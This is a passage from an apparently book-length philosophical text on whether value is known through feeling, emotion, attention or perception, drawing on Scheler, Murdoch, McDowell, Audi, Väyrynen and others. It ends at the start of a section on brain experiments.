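A preference account of the general good is harder to defend against Street's argument than an account of what is good for Ann, because most of its supporters want to count everyone equally. If they think everyone counts equally whatever anyone favours, they are realists about that claim and must explain how they know it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that reason grasps it. If the claim instead rests on people's attitudes, it faces a different problem, because few parents would give a stranger's child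 the same weight as their own, even after much reflection.

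## Is value given in feeling?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer turn to reason partly because they distrust beliefs and feelings that natural selection can explain. Other philosophers think people learn what is good mainly by feeling it. On their view, someone who felt nothing about the valley could know every fact about its patients and beeches and still miss what is good about saving either.

### From the moral sense to correct love

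Francis Hutcheson, whom Price opposed, argued in 1725 that people have a moral sense. He thought they approve of kindness as soon as they notice it, without working out whether it will benefit them. In the same way, they find honey sweet without deciding to. A fertile field can do a farmer as much good as a generous friend, but the farmer approves of the friend in a way he doesn't approve of the field. Hutcheson concluded that self-interest could not explain approval.

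He saw no conflict between this sense and calculation, since people needed feeling to know that benevolence is good but could use arithmetic to measure it. In the same book he wrote that the best action produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers, and he offered formulas for comparing people's merit. If *M* is the amount of good a person does, *B* her benevolence and *A* her ability, then *M* = *B* × *A*. When a poor woman and a rich one give the same sum, the poor woman must be more benevolent, because *B* = *M* ÷ *A* and her *A* is smaller.

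Our moral sense could have been different, though. If it approved of cruelty, Hutcheson's theory would seem to offer us no way to discover our mistake. Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna, tried to solve this problem in 1889 by comparing feeling with judgement. People believe many things out of habit, but someone who sees that nothing can be both round and not round is also aware that she is judging correctly. Brentano thought that love can come with the same awareness. Liking a flavour is a blind instinct, whereas people who love knowledge experience their love as correct. If another species loved error and hated insight, we would call their love perverse rather than treat it as a difference in taste.

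For Brentano, the good is what it is correct to love, and the better is what it is correct to prefer. On this early fitting-attitude account, a whole population could be incorrect in loving cruelty. The account depends on people being able to tell from their own experience that a love is correct, but people who love incorrectly might feel just as sure.

### Feeling a value

The German philosopher Max Scheler, who partly followed Brentano, worked out the most detailed theory of value feeling in a book on ethics published in two parts, in 1913 and 1916. He was one of the early phenomenologists, who tried to describe experience as it appears, before anyone explains it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011), he agreed with Kant that ethics doesn't rest on consequences or happiness. But he thought people find its basis in their experience of values, not in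 Kant's formal law of reason.

He began by separating feelings of something from mere feeling-states. A toothache is a state, since it has a cause but isn't about anything. A feeling of something is intentional, which in philosophy means directed at an object. Scheler pointed out that one person may suffer a pain, while another calmly endures the same pain and a third even enjoys it. The pain is the state, and suffering, enduring and enjoying are ways of feeling it. Similarly, Ines might feel the beauty of the beeches on a day when she is tired and low. Critics who say that we learn only about ourselves from feelings are right about states like toothache, but Scheler would say they have overlooked feelings of something.

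According to Scheler, people feel values as directly as they see colours. An oak looks magnificent as well as green. People can find a stranger repellent or a room friendly without being able to say which features make it so, and can think a poem beautiful for years before finding out why. He concluded that an object has value for us before we perceive or know it.

The examples support a weaker claim, that people can respond to a thing's value before they can list the features that give it that value. The response may still depend on information about those features. For example, a low ceiling or a faint smell of damp may affect a visitor who hasn't consciously noticed either.

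Scheler also thought that love makes this knowledge possible. He described love as a movement towards the deeper value of a person or thing, and hate as a movement that degrades it. A teacher who loves her pupils may well notice promise that an indifferent examiner misses. But she may also see promise that isn't there, so Scheler needs a way to tell these cases apart.

### An order that people discover

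Scheler held that values come in ranks, and that people feel which rank is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five, from pleasure at the bottom to holiness at the top.

| Rank | What belongs to it | An example from the valley |
|---|---|---|
| **Holiness** | The sacred | An old shrine among the beeches |
| **Culture** | Beauty, justice, knowledge | The beauty of the forest |
| **Vitality** | Health, vigour | A patient's recovery |
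| **Utility** | The useful | A good road |
| **Pleasure** | What pleases the senses | An ice cream by the car park |

An encyclopedia entry, *Scheler, Max (1874–1928)*, lists four ranks of value, with no separate rank for the useful. Both lists rank kinds of value, so people can disagree about which things have them. A cow has a different value for a Hindu than for a rancher, but Scheler thought the holy ranks above the vital for both of them.

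He named several marks of higher rank. One is that a person who feels a higher value feels it as lasting, even though the thing that has the value may not last, as when a fire destroys a great painting. It makes sense to enjoy a bath for half an hour, but it seems absurd to tell someone that you love them until Thursday. Higher values also bring deeper fulfilment and lose less when people share them. Half a length of cloth is worth about half as much as the whole. The same is not true of half a painting, but any number of people can enjoy the whole painting together.

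The encyclopedia entry compares these marks with Jeremy Bentham's method of adding up pleasures by features such as duration and intensity. If the marks determined rank, anyone could score two values on each mark and calculate which value was higher. Scheler denied that the ranking could be derived this way. He thought people grasp it only in an act he called preferring.

For Scheler, to prefer is to recognise that one value is higher than another, whereas to choose is to select between things one could do. A woman can prefer roses to carnations when no one is offering her either. A person can also recognise the higher value and choose the lower one. He may see that his health matters more than another bowl of ice cream and eat the ice cream anyway. Preferences can also be wrong, because preferring reveals the order of values rather than creating it.

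So Scheler's theory contains an ordering, just as a preference account does, and the two orderings could even be the same. Suppose Ines ranks the forest's beauty above the convenience of a road. On a preference account, beauty ranks higher for her because she favours it, perhaps once she is fully informed. Scheler would say that she has correctly felt that it is higher. If numbers can represent the ranking, the same numbers can represent it on both accounts.

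A ranking of values still doesn't tell the county what to do. Health belongs to vitality and the beauty of the forest to culture, so the forest seems to take priority. But if the ordering were lexical, so that a higher value always took priority, the county should let any number of people die to save one beautiful tree. Scheler had a partial answer, because he agreed with Kant that persons have absolute value, and a patient who dies is a person as well as a living body. Nicolai Hartmann, who developed Scheler's ethics in the 1920s, added that lower values can be stronger, meaning that it is worse to violate them. Murder is worse than bad taste even if beauty ranks above survival. This is sensible, but people who have felt the rank of every value must still judge how rank and strength together determine which outcome is better.

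Scheler thought that each person and culture has an ethos, its own way of ranking values, and he explained some of the differences as distortions. The fox in the fable calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them, but he still thinks sweetness is good. A person full of ressentiment, a lasting and helpless envy, comes to feel that sweetness itself is worthless. It is hard to say whose feelings are distorted. Scheler took the idea of ressentiment from Nietzsche, who had used it against Christian values, and a follower of Nietzsche could say that a monk ranks holiness above health because he envies the healthy.

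### Does the right hemisphere know better?

The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist has brought Scheler's ranking to a new audience by connecting it with the two halves of the brain. In *A Revolution in Thought?*, an edited lecture from February 2024, he says the left hemisphere pays narrow attention to things a person wants to get hold of, while the right pays broad attention to everything else. He assigns pleasure and utility to the left and suggests that the right better understands beauty, goodness and truth. He calls these three values "ontological primitives", meaning basic features of reality rather than human inventions. He also suggests that the left hemisphere cannot comprehend the holy at all.

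An experiment by Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017), reported in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, gives some support to part of this. They tested J.W., a man whose surgeons had cut the band of fibres connecting his brain's hemispheres. He watched short wordless plays in which one character was kinder than another, then pointed to the character he thought nicer. In the main set, only the characters' intentions showed which was kinder. For example, one knocked over a shelf on purpose and another did so by accident, with the same result. J.W. picked the character with better intentions in 20 of 26 trials with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, but in 14 of 26 with his right hand, about what guessing would give.

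On easier plays, in which the kinder character also brought about the better result, the patient scored 8 out of 8 with his left hand and 2 out of 8 with his right. When asked to explain one of his right-hand answers, he said that girls with blonde hair can't be trusted. Steckler and colleagues point out that "nicer" need not be a moral word. They also note that in earlier studies, which used verbal stories, the disconnected left hemisphere produced reliable moral judgements based on outcomes. So the result may depend partly on the question. It also comes from one patient and concerns reading people's intentions, only a small part of knowing what is good.

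Research on emotion does not support a simple division between the hemispheres. Patients with damage to the right hemisphere often do worse at recognising emotion in voices and faces. But Palomero-Gallagher and Amunts (2021), in *A short review on emotion processing*, describe an analysis of more than a hundred brain-imaging studies of emotional faces that found activity on both sides. Where faces showing negative emotions activated one side more, it was the left, contrary to a leading theory that links negative emotions to the right. Palomero-Gallagher and Amunts recommend giving up the idea that either hemisphere specialises in emotion as a whole, because emotion depends on several networks, some of which may rely more on the left and others on the right.

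In 2026, researchers were still arguing about how the hemispheres divide positive and negative emotion. *Explicit and Implicit Emotion Processing*, published in April, describes the question as open. *Hemispheric dissociation of anxiety and autonomic arousal during lateral visual field viewing*, a case report from May, adds that theories that assume one fixed pattern for everybody have trouble explaining how much individuals differ.

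The neuroscientist Michael Spezio objects to McGilchrist's theory more broadly. In *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain* (2026), he tests the theory on metaphor, because McGilchrist attributes understanding metaphor to the right hemisphere. In one study of brain-damaged patients, everyone with a specific difficulty with metaphor had damage to the left hemisphere. A pooled analysis of thirty imaging studies, with 480 participants, found five regions active in understanding metaphor, all in the left hemisphere.

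McGilchrist had answered an earlier round of such criticism in *A response to commentators* (2019). He wrote that most neuroscientists start with a function and ask where in the brain it is, whereas he starts with a hemisphere and asks what it is like. A new Ferrari and an old banger carry out much the same functions, but in importantly different ways. Fraser Watts, replying to Spezio, thinks that brain scans may therefore be irrelevant and that studies of brain damage mostly favour McGilchrist. He adds that one could keep McGilchrist's two modes of thought as a proposal in psychology and drop the claim about hemispheres. The brain research would then no longer support the proposal.

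Even if McGilchrist is right about the hemispheres, his conclusion about value needs another argument. He trusts the right hemisphere partly because patients who depend on the left are more prone to delusions, such as insisting that a paralysed arm works. A doctor can check whether the arm moves, but there is no similar test of whether the holy ranks above the useful. The right hemisphere's good record on arms and faces is therefore weak evidence that it is right about holiness. McGilchrist also says it is impossible for machines to become like people, but the brain research gives little support for this either. For example, phones can recognise faces, a task for which most people rely more on the right hemisphere than on the left.

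### Tom and the spaniel

Contemporary philosophers who think value is given in feeling usually discuss ordinary emotions, and many of them say that emotions are perceptions of value. Christine Tappolet, Sabine Döring and Michael Milona have defended versions of this perceptual theory. On this view, to be angry at something is to experience it as offensive, and to fear something is to experience it as dangerous.

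Suppose Tom is afraid of his neighbour's spaniel. He knows it is old and friendly and has never bitten anyone, but his heart pounds whenever it trots towards him. The spaniel is harmless however Tom feels, so the American philosopher Robert Solomon was wrong to hold that fearing something is a kind of judgement that makes it dangerous. If Tom's fear were an ordinary judgement, he would be contradicting himself, judging the dog both dangerous and safe.

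The perceptual theory does better. It treats Tom's fear like the bent look of Huemer's half-submerged stick. Milona, in *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion* (2024), also mentions that emotions and sense experiences are both directed at objects, that there is something it is like to have them, and that both arguably justify beliefs. If a different dog snarled at Tom, his fear might be a good reason to think it dangerous, just as seeing a puddle is a good reason to think the ground is wet.

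But the comparison breaks down when we ask whether Tom is being unreasonable. Most people would say that his fear is irrational, and nobody would say that about the look of the stick. The objection, which Milona takes from Michael Brady and others, runs as follows:

1. We can sometimes assess emotions as rational or irrational, and as supported by good or bad reasons.
2. We can never assess perceptual experiences in this way.
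3. So emotions are not perceptual experiences.

The objection can be made without appealing to stubborn fears like Tom's. Milona imagines a basketball coach who is angry with a player for missing the decisive shot. The coach thinks the player didn't care because he practised less than the others, but should know that the player was recovering from an injury. The coach's unjustified anger results from his reasoning, whereas seeing an orange ball doesn't result from reasoning, good or bad.

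Tappolet has suggested that emotions are a special sort of perception that, unlike sight, we can assess for reasons. This saves the theory, but Milona sees a danger. Perceptual theorists want emotions to be a starting point for knowledge of value, as sight is for knowledge of tables. If an emotion needs reasons of its own, knowledge of value seems to start with those reasons instead. Döring has denied that we can ever properly assess emotions in this way. That preserves the likeness to sight but contradicts what almost everyone would say about the coach.

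Milona rejects the second premise by distinguishing fundamental reasons from non-fundamental ones. Jake may have a reason to be at work this evening, but being somewhere isn't a response to reasons, since his coffee mug can be at work too. His reason to be there is really a reason to go there, or to intend to go. Milona thinks reasons for emotions are also fundamentally reasons for intentions. We can have such reasons for sense experiences as well. For example, a birdwatcher's reason to hear the dawn chorus is a reason to get up early and listen.

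Saying that Tom has good reason not to fear the spaniel would mean, roughly, that he has good reason to do something about his fear, such as spending time with the dog. Milona supports this with cases in which people know that an emotion is misleading but are not open to criticism for having it. Someone frightened by a horror film may be an example, because she knows that nothing threatens her and yet has not made a mistake.

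This fits Tom quite well, because we may be criticising him for letting the fear persist. It fits less well when a dog really is snarling. If someone asks Tom why he is afraid, he will mention the dog's teeth, and he seems to be giving a reason to fear the dog, not a reason to intend anything about his own mind. Milona's theory also has to explain how the dog's teeth differ from the threats of the demon who wants admiration, since those threats don't make it fitting to admire him.

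### Fear as an attitude

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni agree that emotions make us aware of value but deny that they are perceptions. Besides the point about reasons, they note that Tom can't be afraid of a dog unless he is already aware of it in some other way, such as by seeing or imagining it, whereas he can see a dog without already being aware of it.

Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, explains their alternative by comparing emotions with beliefs. To believe that it is raining is to take that thought as true, and to conjecture that it is raining is to take the same thought as probable. The thought itself is only about rain, and its truth or probability is part of the attitude we take to it. Similarly, Tom's fear is about a dog, and fearing the dog is a way of taking it as dangerous. His fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous, so his fear of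 the spaniel is unfitting. Since beliefs and emotions are both attitudes, it is no surprise that we ask for reasons for both.

Milona (2021) prefers to treat danger as part of what fear represents. He thinks perceptual theorists should distinguish emotions by what they represent, much as one might distinguish sight from hearing.

Jean Moritz Müller thinks that Deonna and Teroni's own argument defeats their view. Someone who asks "Why are you afraid of the dog?" may want to know what caused the fear, and the answer could be that you had drunk too much coffee. More often they want to know what it is about the dog that you fear. As Deonna and Teroni say, "Why do you perceive the dog?" makes no sense when asked in this second way. But "Why do you notice the danger?" and "Why are you aware of it?" make no sense either. So if this difference shows that fear isn't perception, it also shows that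 fear isn't any other form of awareness.

One could reply that a belief held for good reasons can amount to knowledge, even though "Why do you believe it is raining?" asks for a person's reasons and "Why do you know it is raining?" sounds odd. Likewise, a fear felt for good reasons might amount to awareness of danger, even though it makes sense to ask for a person's reasons for the fear but not for the awareness. Müller could answer that someone with good enough reasons to fear the dog has already noticed the danger, so the fear adds no awareness.

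### Noticing first, feeling afterwards

That answer leads to an objection that Kevin Mulligan raised in 2004 and Müller has developed:

1. If Tom is afraid of a dog, he is afraid of it because it seems dangerous to him.
2. He can't respond to the danger unless he is already aware of it, or seems to be.
3. So the fear depends on an awareness of danger and cannot be what provides it.

In support of step 1, Müller asks us to imagine someone who is angry about a remark, but not because it seems at all offensive to him. This description hardly makes sense. We also say that people meet danger with fear or respond to courage with admiration, but we don't say that they meet a sunset with perception.

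In *Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value*, Müller proposes that emotions acknowledge value instead of revealing it. Acknowledging people as colleagues requires treating them as colleagues should be treated, and doing so because they are colleagues, so being pleasant to them to get promoted doesn't count. Similarly, a person who admires protesters for their courage acknowledges that courage, while someone who shrugs may know they are brave without acknowledging it.

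Deonna and Teroni can dispute step 2 by saying that Tom responds to the snarl and the bared teeth, which he can see without yet being aware of danger. They can add that his fear then takes an animal with those features as dangerous. A perceptual theorist can dispute step 1 by saying that Tom's fear is the dog's seeming dangerous to him. That would explain why Müller's description makes no sense, since it would be a contradiction to say that Tom feared a dog that didn't seem dangerous to him. But "he is afraid because it seems dangerous" would then explain the fear by citing the same fear, and people who say this appear to be giving a real explanation.

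*Honing the Haptics of the Heart*, a 2026 defence of the perceptual theory, uses touch to answer the objection that emotions feel like responses rather than perceptions. Philosophers tend to model perception on sight, which seems to leave the observer out, whereas touch involves her. Someone who strokes a blanket feels the wool and her own fingers together, and how it feels depends on how she moves her hand. Emotions could involve us in this way and still be perceptions. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on how emotions feel. It is a weaker answer to Müller's point about reasons, because no one feels the warmth of a stove in the light of its warmth. The paper also defends the theory against the objection from reasons, so the dispute is far from settled.

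Tom's spaniel is a problem for Müller too. Tom believes the dog is harmless. If his fear is a response to danger he seems to have noticed, the spaniel must seem dangerous to him in some way that is neither his belief nor his fear. This looks very much like the appearance that perceptual theorists talk about, except that it comes before the fear.

Scheler had a place for such a state because he distinguished feeling a value from responding to it emotionally. He could agree with Müller that fear and admiration are responses and say that value feeling comes before them. The objection is therefore stronger against current perceptual theories than against his. But when Tom examines his own experience, he may find only the sight of the dog, the thought that it might bite and his pounding heart. And if an awareness of value comes before emotion, it need not be a feeling. People could learn of danger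 from teeth and snarls by ordinary inference, perhaps too quickly to notice. Patients who lose emotional responses after damage to the frontal lobes may help to show whether people need feeling to be aware of value.

### How could a feeling be about value?

Perceptual theorists also have to explain why fear represents danger rather than good luck. Ballard says in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* (2024) that only one of them, Jesse Prinz, has tried. On Prinz's theory, emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and fear represents danger because it has the function of detecting it, much as a smoke alarm represents fire.

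Ballard objects that this makes the pairing of feelings with values arbitrary. If an engineer connected the alarm's sound to a water leak instead, it would mean a leak. On Prinz's theory, it seems, the cold dread people feel before an operation could likewise have represented good luck if it had been wired up differently. Ballard finds it hard to believe that the feeling and the value have so little to do with each other.

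Prinz could accept this, since the taste of sugar might also have signalled poison in creatures with a different history. But a theorist who accepts it gives up part of what drew Scheler and Brentano to feeling, the thought that people who feel a value can see from the feeling itself that it is right. She also makes value feeling a good candidate for computation, because it then works like an alarm that detects danger, which engineers can build.

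Danger is also an easier case than general value. If Tom wants to know whether his fear of a dog is accurate, he can ask how many people it has bitten. It is much harder to name an emotion that relates to "better overall" as fear does to danger. If the county chose the hospital, Ines might grieve for the beeches, and if it chose the forest, she might pity a neighbour who died on the long drive. Her grief may make her aware of the forest's worth, and her pity of the worth of her neighbour's life, but neither feeling is a comparison of the two. Scheler thought we make such comparisons through preferring, and perceptual theorists who leave it out need another account of how we compare values.

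## Can value be seen by attending closely to a particular case?

Grief for the beeches and pity for a neighbour may each draw Ines's attention to something she had overlooked. Some philosophers think the attention matters more than the feeling. They hold that people learn what is good by looking patiently at one person or thing, often before comparing it with anything else.

### A mother-in-law looks again

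The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch gave the best-known example in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in The Yale Review (1964). A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile, and she dislikes D's accent and clothes. But M is a very correct person and behaves beautifully to D throughout. She tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually D comes to seem refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and spontaneous instead of undignified. To ensure that the change is only in M's mind, Murdoch lets readers suppose that the couple have emigrated or that D has died.

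A record of M's choices would look the same before and after, so an economist working from it would give her the same utility function in both periods. Yet M seems to have done something worthwhile. Murdoch's broader aim was to criticize a picture of morality that she found in Stuart Hampshire's work and compared to a visit to a shop, where a person looks neutrally at the goods and then chooses by an act of will. M has nothing to choose, and her effort goes into how she describes D to herself. The shopping picture treats that description as finished before morality begins.

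The example is a problem for theories that derive value from choice, but not for every preference account. A defender of the choice theories could reply that M would now behave differently in other circumstances. If asked for her honest opinion of D, she would say kinder things than she would have said three years ago. Murdoch answered that this could also be true of a woman whose opinion had simply flipped, with nothing going on in her mind in between, and she seems right that the reply leaves out M's effort. But a preference theorist who counts attitudes as well as choices can easily describe the change, since M once disliked D's manner and now likes it. David Lewis, who tied value to the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing, even recommended something close to what M does.

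Murdoch thought that M is trying to see D justly or lovingly as well as accurately, and that nobody ever completes such a task. She didn't claim that M must be right. She admitted that in real life some people might say M deludes herself, perhaps because she can't bear to think her son made a mistake. Murdoch asked readers to picture a case in which love or justice moves M. So the example doesn't show how to distinguish discovery from wishful thinking.

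### Values and colours

If M did discover something, it is hard to say what it was. No instrument could detect D's refreshing simplicity, and a creature that nothing could charm or offend would not understand what M meant. The philosopher John McDowell suggested in 1985 that values are like colours in this respect. A ripe tomato is red even in a closed fridge, but nobody can explain its redness, in the ordinary sense, without mentioning how it would look to people with normal sight in ordinary light. He thought values could be real in the same way, even though nobody can describe them without referring to a sensibility.

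A tomato is red if it would cause a certain experience, but according to Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, McDowell proposed that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit *merited* responses in appropriate people. An old spaniel may reliably frighten Tom without meriting his fear. McDowell's view is therefore a kind of fitting-attitude account, unlike that of Lewis, for whom the response people would have in ideal conditions determines what is valuable.

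Millgram argues in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* that if values were like colours, we should be able to change a thing's value the way we change its colour, by putting something like a layer of paint between it and the people who look at it. But if the county sprayed a car park with a scent that filled every visitor with awe, it would be absurd to conclude that the car park had become magnificent. McDowell can answer that the scent changes how people respond to the car park, not the response it merits. This answer relies entirely on merit, which has no parallel in the case of colour, since nobody asks whether a painted door deserves to look green.

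McDowell compared values to secondary qualities such as colour in reply to Mackie, who thought objective values too strange to exist. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds two ways to read the reply. The reading that keeps values real doesn't answer Mackie, and the one that answers him puts their reality in doubt. We seem to face the same choice about merit. If facts about merit hold whatever anyone feels, they are the sort Mackie found strange. If the feelings of suitable people settle them, they aren't strange, but then people with a different sensibility may be no more mistaken than bees, which see colours that we don't. McDowell thought we can judge which things merit which responses only from within the sensibility we have, and he doubted that anyone could write the right sensibility down as rules.

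### The burning cat

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined turning a corner and seeing young hoodlums pour petrol over a cat and set it on fire. He wrote that you don't need to work out whether this is wrong, because you can see that it is.

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues that people can see an act's wrongness as well as the act itself, even though wrongness has no shape or colour. Suppose a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him. A dog could see him do it without seeing that it is wrong. A human onlooker sees what he does and also has a sense of its wrongness, which she feels is connected with the facts that make it wrong. Audi says she perceives the wrong when that sense and the sight form a single experience. He compares this with seeing that someone is furious, which people do by seeing a red face and hearing shouts.

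But wrongness doesn't cause the tea to spill in the way that anger causes the red face. Audi replies that we can know a thing by what produces it as well as by its effects. The onlooker sees the scalding, and the scalding makes the act wrong, so the wrongness itself need not cause anything. This gives Moore's followers an answer to the objection that nobody can know about facts that have no effects. The answer works only if the onlooker reliably responds to the features that make acts wrong, which Street calls into question.

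Audi denies that moral perception takes a special moral faculty. He mentions face recognition, in which the brain may have to process information without drawing an inference. If he is right, people can literally see that an act is wrong. Nothing in his account suggests that an algorithm couldn't do the processing.

Werner (2016), in *Moral perception and the contents of experience*, argues more directly that experience can represent badness. He starts from psychological research on people who lack normal emotional empathy. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, restates this kind of argument with two characters, Norma and Alex, who both watch the cat burn. Norma feels revulsion, and the act strikes her as bad at once. Alex feels nothing of the kind. He knows from the cat's cries that it is in distress, he has learned that causing such distress is bad, and he puts the two together.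 The argument is then:

1. Norma and Alex see the same colours, shapes and movements, but their experiences as a whole differ.
2. The best explanation is that badness is part of what Norma perceives and not part of what Alex perceives.
3. So people can perceive badness.

In *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* (2023), Werner describes contentful moral perception as the view that we can perceive moral properties in the same sense that we perceive tables and tigers.

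### A quick inference instead

Väyrynen rejects step 2. A trained physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber may say that she sees a proton going by. Her response is reliable, needs no working out, and carries a conviction that a beginner would lack. It still seems more natural to say that she sees the trail and that training has made the next thought automatic. Few people would conclude that her eyes present the proton to her. Norma may likewise see the fire and the cat's distress, then think that this is bad so quickly that she doesn't notice the transition. Her moral beliefs have shaped her feelings over many years, which would explain why she seems to experience the fire, the revulsion and the badness together.

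Väyrynen thinks this explanation is simpler, because everyone already accepts that people have feelings and make habitual inferences. It also covers more cases. A photograph of a street child or a written report about one can strike us as showing something terrible, just as seeing the child in person can. If we use the same ability in all three cases, it is unlikely to be a form of sight.

Audi has a partial answer. A child who does not yet have any idea of injustice may be upset at seeing a nurse give medicine to a feverish boy and none to an equally feverish girl. The child has no moral belief to use as a premise, so it would be odd to say that she infers anything. But Väyrynen allows for transitions that are more like recognising a pattern than reasoning from premises, which brings the two views close together. Both accept that a trained observer responds at once, without conscious reasoning,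 to facts that anybody could see. The remaining question is where in the mind the response occurs, and experiments with moral words may have some bearing on it.

### Does it matter for knowledge?

Milona, in *On the Epistemological Significance of Value Perception*, argues that people who study value can leave to others the question of whether value is ever part of what we see. He imagines a toddler who laughs as she remembers pushing another child into the mud. Then she thinks of the child's pain and embarrassment, and the push suddenly strikes her as wrong. She is only remembering the push, and it didn't seem wrong to her when she did it. Yet her new belief seems as well founded as it would be if the wrongness had struck her at the time. If imagination can support beliefs about value as well as sight can, it makes little difference whether we ever see value itself.

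Milona considers an exception in which Cindy imagines killing her rival Lenny, and it seems to her an excellent idea. She feels how bad it is only when she has stabbed him and sees him gasping on the floor. Perhaps nobody could imagine the scene vividly enough to learn this in advance. Even if so, she learns it because she is vividly aware of his suffering, and she would learn just as much if the badness struck her in thought without being part of what she saw.

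This is convincing, and it matters for the valley because the county hasn't built the hospital, so nobody can look at it. Anyone who compares the two futures has to imagine at least one of them. Defenders of moral perception can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* does on their behalf, that they claimed only that sight justifies some moral beliefs. But they then need a second account for imagined cases. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, thinks intuitionists are better off, since an intuition can be about an actual cat or a hypothetical one.

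Faraci argues in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2014) that, even in cases involving actual cats, establishing moral perception would provide only half of what we need to explain moral knowledge as a kind of empirical knowledge, and that the other half is unlikely to follow. The inference account is also incomplete, because Norma, like Donald with his mosquito net, must already know that suffering is bad, and neither quick inference nor good eyesight explains how she learned that.

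### Attunement

Murdoch's M learns hardly anything new about D's behaviour, and if D is dead she can learn nothing new by watching her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes similar experiences in his essay *On attunement*. He uses "attunement" to mean a "meaning-laden receptivity to the world", in which a person becomes less concerned with herself and something outside her seems deeply important. One of his examples comes from the novelist Zadie Smith, who for years heard Joni Mitchell's singing as a sort of wailing. One day her husband played it in the car on the way to the ruins of Tintern Abbey, and she hated it as usual. She walked into the abbey, looked at the green hills, and found herself humming. After that, Mitchell's songs moved her to uncontrollable tears.

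Carlsmith writes that what people see in such experiences is "often the same old facts", with a new resonance. If so, these experiences are hard to reconcile with the theory that the good is what people would want with full information, because Smith didn't need more information about the songs. They also don't fit the idea that a person's values are her strongest desires. Hunger, lust and fear are often more intense than attunement, but Carlsmith trusts attunement far more when he decides what to do with his life.

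He says these experiences pull him towards the view that value is independent of us, though he thinks that view is probably false. His report is useful evidence because his theory didn't lead him to expect these experiences. He also offers a rival explanation, that he may simply trust some experiences of caring more than others, and that these have a deeper and more lasting effect on what he wants. Attunement would then reveal the pattern of his own concerns. David Hume said something similar about murder in a passage that New Philosopher's *Seeing the good* quotes. He thought you won't find the vice in the act, however closely you examine it, until you look into "your own breast" and find disapproval there.

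The way the experience feels can't decide between these explanations. Smith felt she was recognising a beauty that had been there all along. But someone who comes to like olives at thirty may also feel that she has been missing something, and few people would infer that olives have a value independent of anyone's palate. She may only have been missing a pleasure that was available to people like her. The fact that attunement directs attention outwards doesn't settle the question either, because desire does the same, as when a thirsty man thinks about water and not about his thirst.

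But the rival explanation also has a weakness. To say that Smith had cared about such music all along, we need some reason other than the fact that she later loved it. Otherwise any change of heart could count as discovering what a person really cared about.

### How could anyone tell?

Suppose M has a neighbour who also came to find her own daughter-in-law delightful, but only after the young woman began driving her to the shops. Both women sincerely say the same things. If M has seen something and the neighbour has merely acquired a preference, there should be some way to tell the two cases apart.

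M might be more open to correction. If a friend reports that D mocks waiters when M isn't there, M will think again, as she would if she had misread a road sign. Audi notes that people can misperceive a wrong. A vigorous exchange that two friends planned may look like intimidation until an onlooker learns of the plan. The facts that make an act wrong are often visible to anyone, so observers can check one another. But the neighbour might also cool towards her daughter-in-law on hearing about the waiters, since new information changes preferences too.

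The harder case is a friend who agrees with M about everything D has ever said or done and still finds D vulgar. When two lines look unequal, we can measure them. Väyrynen points out that someone who doubts a moral appearance usually imagines the situation from another point of view instead, or looks for a relevant feature she missed. If M and her friend have both done this and still disagree, they have nothing to measure that would settle it. Murdoch saw that bringing in other observers would raise the question of which of them were competent to judge.

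M did correct herself in one respect, by noticing that she was jealous. That is a good reason to distrust her first opinion of D, because jealousy would have made D seem vulgar whether or not she was. It is less of a reason to trust the second opinion, because M loves her son and would like him to have married well, and that wish could have made D seem delightful whatever she was like.

Stability is a weaker test. Carlsmith gives weight to experiences whose effects last, and M's view of D would be less credible if D seemed charming only after M had had a drink. But tastes and prejudices can last a lifetime. Väyrynen discusses a person who is still disgusted by affection between two men long after deciding that there is nothing wrong with it. A change in how things look isn't necessarily a bad sign either. Many people who stop believing that it is all right to eat meat come to see a plate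 of it differently. But they can't use the new appearance as independent evidence for their new belief, because the belief came first.

Agreement among independent observers is the most promising test. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A shared bias removes this advantage. Mothers-in-law of M's class and generation, for example, might all have found D vulgar.

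The observers should therefore differ in background and in what they stand to gain, and they should form their opinions separately. We also have to choose them without knowing their answers. If we call people competent only when they see D as M does, they are bound to agree, so their agreement doesn't support M's view. McDowell's appeal to "appropriate" people has this problem unless we can identify them in some other way. We could choose people who have known D for years, have nothing to gain from praising her and can predict what she will do. For example, someone who sees D as spontaneous rather than rude might correctly expect her to be the first to help when a neighbour falls ill.

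We can test M's description by predicting how D will behave, because "spontaneous" and "rude" partly describe behavior. Such predictions help much less in judging whether D's spontaneity is worth more than the polish she lacks, or whether the hospital is better than the forest.

The county could try something similar with that question by sending fifty residents to spend a month walking in the forest and a month visiting patients who live far from a hospital, with half starting in the forest. If their verdicts depended on the order, it would be hard to believe that they were seeing which was better. If nearly all of them reached the same verdict, including Tom the builder, who wanted the contract, self-interest could not easily explain it. But Lewis's theory predicts agreement as much as Murdoch's does, because people with similar dispositions should come to value the same things once they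 know them well. To separate the two theories, we would need a case in which everyone valued the wrong thing after looking as carefully as anyone could, and more looking would not reveal the mistake.

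## What do experiments on the brain and on perception show?

Experimenters could not produce such a case, because they would first have to know which things are good. But they can study how people and other animals come to favour one thing over another. Some have looked for something like a utility function in the brain, and others for signs that people notice moral matters before they have time to think.

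### What a monkey will pay for juice

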